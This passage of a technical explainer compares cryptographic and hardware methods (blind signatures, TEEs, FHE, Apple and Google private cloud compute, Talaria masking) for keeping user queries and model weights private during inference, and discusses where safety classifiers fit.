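The next table shows what the owner, or a platform acting for it, learns when a hospital runs the model for its own doctors, assuming the program sends only what the method requires.

| Method | Question | Answer | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation with tokens | Hash only | Hidden | Every question |
| Obfuscation with one key per customer | Hidden | Hidden | None |
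| Fingerprinting without billing | Hidden | Hidden | None |
| Fingerprinting with billing (OML 1.0) | Full text or a hash | Hidden, except answers to testers | Every reported question |
| TEE without tokens | Hidden | Hidden | Each start of the machine |
| TEE with tokens | Hash only | Hidden | Every question |
| FHE with a public encryption key | Hash only | Visible | Every question |
| FHE with a private encryption key | Visible | Visible | Every question |
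| Functional encryption | Visible | Owner can calculate it | Every question |

The entry for OML 1.0 is uncertain because Cheng and colleagues describe the scheme in two ways. In one, the host sends the platform the question itself. In the other, the platform records only a coded form of it. A fingerprinted model gives users complete privacy until the owner starts billing, and how much privacy they lose then depends on which description applies.

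An owner using FHE sees every diagnosis it decrypts, and also sees the scan if it keeps the encryption key private. With functional encryption, the owner sees the scan but not the diagnosis. Hiding the diagnosis gives the hospital little extra privacy, because the owner can run its own copy of the model on the same scan.

### Hashes of guessable questions

A permission token made from a hash hides a question only if nobody can guess the question. In the earlier example, where the model takes ten yes-or-no symptoms, the owner can hash all 1,024 possible questions in advance and look up each request. A nine-digit patient number has a billion possible values, but a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second could try them all in 100 seconds.

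Nobody could guess the millions of pixel values in a scan. But the same scan always produces the same hash, so the owner can tell when the hospital submits it twice. An owner who obtains a copy of the scan elsewhere can also check whether the hospital has submitted it.

The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number to the question before hashing it, and giving that number to the protected model along with the token. Cheng and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment, which normally includes such a number, as one way to encode the question, but their definition also allows an ordinary hash.

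Even with a random number, the owner knows who asked and when. If a model diagnoses only one disease, the owner can estimate how many patients a clinic tested for it by counting the clinic's requests.

### Approving a question without seeing it

A blind signature lets the owner sign a request without learning what it is signing. In this toy example, every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The owner signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, which is the secret step, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it. The hospital wants a signature for a question whose hash is 5:

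1. The hospital picks a random number, 2, and cubes it to get 8. It multiplies the hash by 8 to get 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the owner.
2. The owner charges for one use and signs the 7. The result, 7⁷, leaves 28.
3. The hospital divides 28 by its random number and gets 14.
4. The protected model checks the signature. The cube of 14 is 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

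The owner has seen 7 and 28, but not 5 or 14. Other hashes combined with other random numbers would also have produced 7, so the owner cannot work out which question it approved. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Blind signatures would work for obfuscated models and TEEs. The owner could still count questions and charge for them, but it could not refuse particular questions or set different prices for them.

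OML 1.0 would need a further change, because the platform could no longer search its records for a tester's question. The host would have to produce the signature to prove it had permission, and a cheating host might wait to buy one until the platform accused it. The platform could prevent this by using a new signing key each day and accusing hosts only after that day's key had expired.

With FHE, the owner has to decrypt the answer, so a blind signature would not hide it. The hospital could instead add a random number to the encrypted answer. In the earlier toy scheme, the pair (42, 797) hides the answer 5. Adding 800 to the second number adds 8 to the answer, making it 13. The owner decrypts 13, and the hospital subtracts 8 to get 5. But a dishonest hospital could disguise the owner's encrypted weights in the same way and get the owner to decrypt them, so the owner would need the usage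 proof described earlier.

As another fix, Cheng and colleagues suggest putting the owner's encryption step in a TEE. The hospital would verify the TEE and send it the scan, and the TEE would return the encrypted scan without showing it to the owner. A similar TEE could decrypt the diagnosis. But the hospital would then have to trust a chip in the owner's machine, and the owner could use the physical attacks described earlier.

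### Cloud services that seal users' data

Several companies now use sealed servers to protect users' data in the cloud. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for such a service, explains that without sealed servers, a provider that controls its own hardware and software can read every question, and one that rents a virtual machine also exposes its users' data to the cloud company.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too complex to run on a phone or laptop. VentureBeat's *Apple's PCC an ambitious attempt at AI privacy revolution* lists five requirements behind the design:

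- **Stateless computation:** the server uses personal data only to answer the request and does not keep it.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the protections are technical and do not depend on outside components.
- **No privileged access:** staff have no special way in, even during a breakdown.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker cannot single out one user's data without a broad attack that Apple could detect.
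- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check the system.

Apple promised to publish the software for every production version (Willison, 2024). The user's device checks a server's attestation against the published versions before sending any data. Most users cannot judge the software themselves, so they depend on researchers to inspect it.

In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, reported that the new Siri runs on a custom Gemini model and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the servers also use Intel's TDX and a Google security chip. Apple added two protections that bear on the attacks described earlier:

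- **A hardware ledger** records all the Google machines in the service. Apple can add entries but cannot delete them.
- **Two independent sources of attestation** vouch for any component that could leak user data if an attacker compromised it. A signing key stolen from one manufacturer should therefore not be enough to forge an attestation.

Apple says it will publish all the software in compiled form and give researchers access to live servers. But it planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them. The announcement is about users' data, and Apple does not promise in it to hide the model's weights from Google.

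Apple alone decides which software its devices trust. Its users therefore have strong protection but not full control, much like the users of a TEE in Cheng and colleagues' tables. MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reported that Apple would ask for users' consent before sending their data there, which gives them some choice over where it goes.

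Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the software that sets up Apple's servers. An outside researcher found the flaw with Apple's public tools and earned $150,000 for it. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the set-up process.

Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced a lasting memory that works across a user's devices. The memory makes an assistant more useful, but gives an attacker more to steal than a server that keeps nothing after each request.

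Smaller teams can build a basic version of such a service. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré describe a prototype they built with an H100 and an AMD processor. Checking both chips added two to six seconds at the start of each chat. They wanted to avoid trusting the cloud company, but they still had to trust Microsoft's Azure because its virtual machines ran code they could not inspect.

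### When the owner and the user distrust each other

A private cloud service checks the server on the user's behalf. If the model's owner also wants to keep its weights from the host, both the owner and the user need to check the server. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) calls this mutual attestation. The owner verifies the TEE before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, and the user verifies it before sending any data.

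Despite the name, the owner and the user both inspect the same program rather than attesting to each other. The owner checks that it cannot leak the weights, and the user checks that it does not store or pass on the questions. A program could pass one check and fail the other. For example, a loader that never leaks the weights might still write every question to a log that the owner can read.

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic requires that the model's owner be able to audit how the program handles the weights, but letting the user audit how it handles their data is optional. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that without this second audit, the user has to trust the owner.

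### Splitting the work between a TEE and the owner's GPU

Running a separate copy of a model in a TEE for each customer takes a lot of memory. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Talaria, a system that leaves the weights on the provider's ordinary GPUs. These GPUs work with the real weights and disguised data, whereas the GPU in the partitioned schemes described earlier worked with disguised weights.

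A confidential virtual machine holds the user's question. It performs the steps that need no secret weights, such as softmax and choosing the next word. For the rest, it adds a mask to the data and sends the result to the GPU. Suppose the weights are [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the data is (1, 1), so the right answer is (4, 6):

1. During set-up, the virtual machine sends the GPU a base pattern, (2, 1). The GPU multiplies it by the weights and returns (5, 8).
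2. For this question, the virtual machine picks a secret number, 10. It multiplies the pattern by 10 to get the mask (20, 10), adds the mask to the data and sends (21, 11).
3. The GPU multiplies this by the weights and returns (54, 86).
4. The virtual machine subtracts 10 × (5, 8) and gets (4, 6).

The virtual machine never receives the weights, and the GPU never receives the unmasked data. The real system uses many base patterns and picks new secret numbers for every word it generates.

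Huang and colleagues tested Talaria with TokenInfer, an attack that tries to reconstruct text from the numbers inside a model. Talaria reduced the share of tokens the attack recovered from 97.56% to 1.34% in users' questions and from 97.51% to 1.25% in the answers. Talaria did not change the model's answers. For Qwen3-8B with 256 tokens of input, each customer's virtual machine needed 8.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16.24 for a full copy of the model.

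The data may still be exposed despite the low recovery rates, because the provider knows the base patterns. In the example, it knows that the first number in the mask is always twice the second, so it can subtract twice 11 from 21. The mask cancels out, leaving −1, the same result the unmasked data would give (1 − 2 × 1).

In a real model, such combinations could reveal the words. Before the first layer, a language model turns each token in its vocabulary into a fixed list of numbers, and the provider has all these lists. The provider could calculate the uncovered combinations for every token in advance, then look up the ones it receives. By default, Talaria uses half as many base patterns as each list has numbers. For a list of 4,096 numbers, that leaves 2,048 combinations uncovered, far more than the provider would need to tell the tokens apart.

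Huang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and tested it with TokenInfer, but they do not report trying a lookup of this kind. At their recommended settings, TokenInfer recovered at most 1.38% of tokens from the uncovered part. When the mask covered only 1% of the possible directions, it still recovered only 6.35%. This is surprisingly low for almost entirely unmasked data, and suggests that the attack was poorly suited to the test.

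More base patterns would hide the data better but reveal more about the weights. In the example, the pattern (2, 1) gives the virtual machine one equation for each column of weights, and a second pattern would let it solve for all the weights. Their secrecy would then depend entirely on keeping the customer out of the TEE.

Talaria also assumes that the provider follows the procedure and does not attack the hardware. The provider keeps the weights on its own GPUs, so the design could make a closed service more private but would not let an owner hand its model to a host.

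### Privacy and harmful requests

Cheng and colleagues promise that hospitals can keep patient data to themselves and that model owners can enforce safety rules before the model answers. A token made from a hash cannot do both, because the owner can't read the request from the hash and so can't tell whether to refuse it.

Owners argue that they need to see requests because some harms are irreversible. A request may also look innocent on its own but suspicious as part of a series. For example, patterns across thousands of accounts revealed the campaigns to copy Claude. Such patterns are much harder to find if a service hides each request and deletes it afterwards.

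Users reply that most of them are doing nothing wrong, and that a company may have to hand over whatever it can read. In the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. Huang and colleagues cite banks, including JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, that restricted their staff's use of ChatGPT. Owners also have commercial reasons to read requests. A rule that at first covers only weapons could later cover topics that are merely embarrassing or politically inconvenient.

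One compromise is to run a safety classifier inside the TEE, where it could refuse dangerous questions without reporting them to anyone. Attestation would show users that the classifier cannot send their questions elsewhere, and show the owner that the host has not removed the classifier. It could also keep a sealed history of each user's requests to look for patterns, although that history would be another target for attackers.

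Users and owners would still disagree about how much of the classifier to publish. Users need to know what it blocks, but anyone with a full copy could practise getting past it. An independent inspector whom both sides trusted could examine it in private.

The dispute is sharper if the classifier reports users as well as refusing their questions. OpenAI has said it plans to make chats unreadable even to itself, but that automated systems may pass serious cases to a small team of human reviewers. Suppose ten in a million questions are dangerous, and a classifier catches nearly all of them but wrongly flags one harmless question in a thousand. For every million questions, the reviewers would receive about 1,010, of which about 1,000 would be harmless. If the classifier only refused, the users who asked those 1,000 questions would lose an answer but keep their privacy. But the owner would not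 learn who had asked the ten dangerous questions, and those people could try another model.
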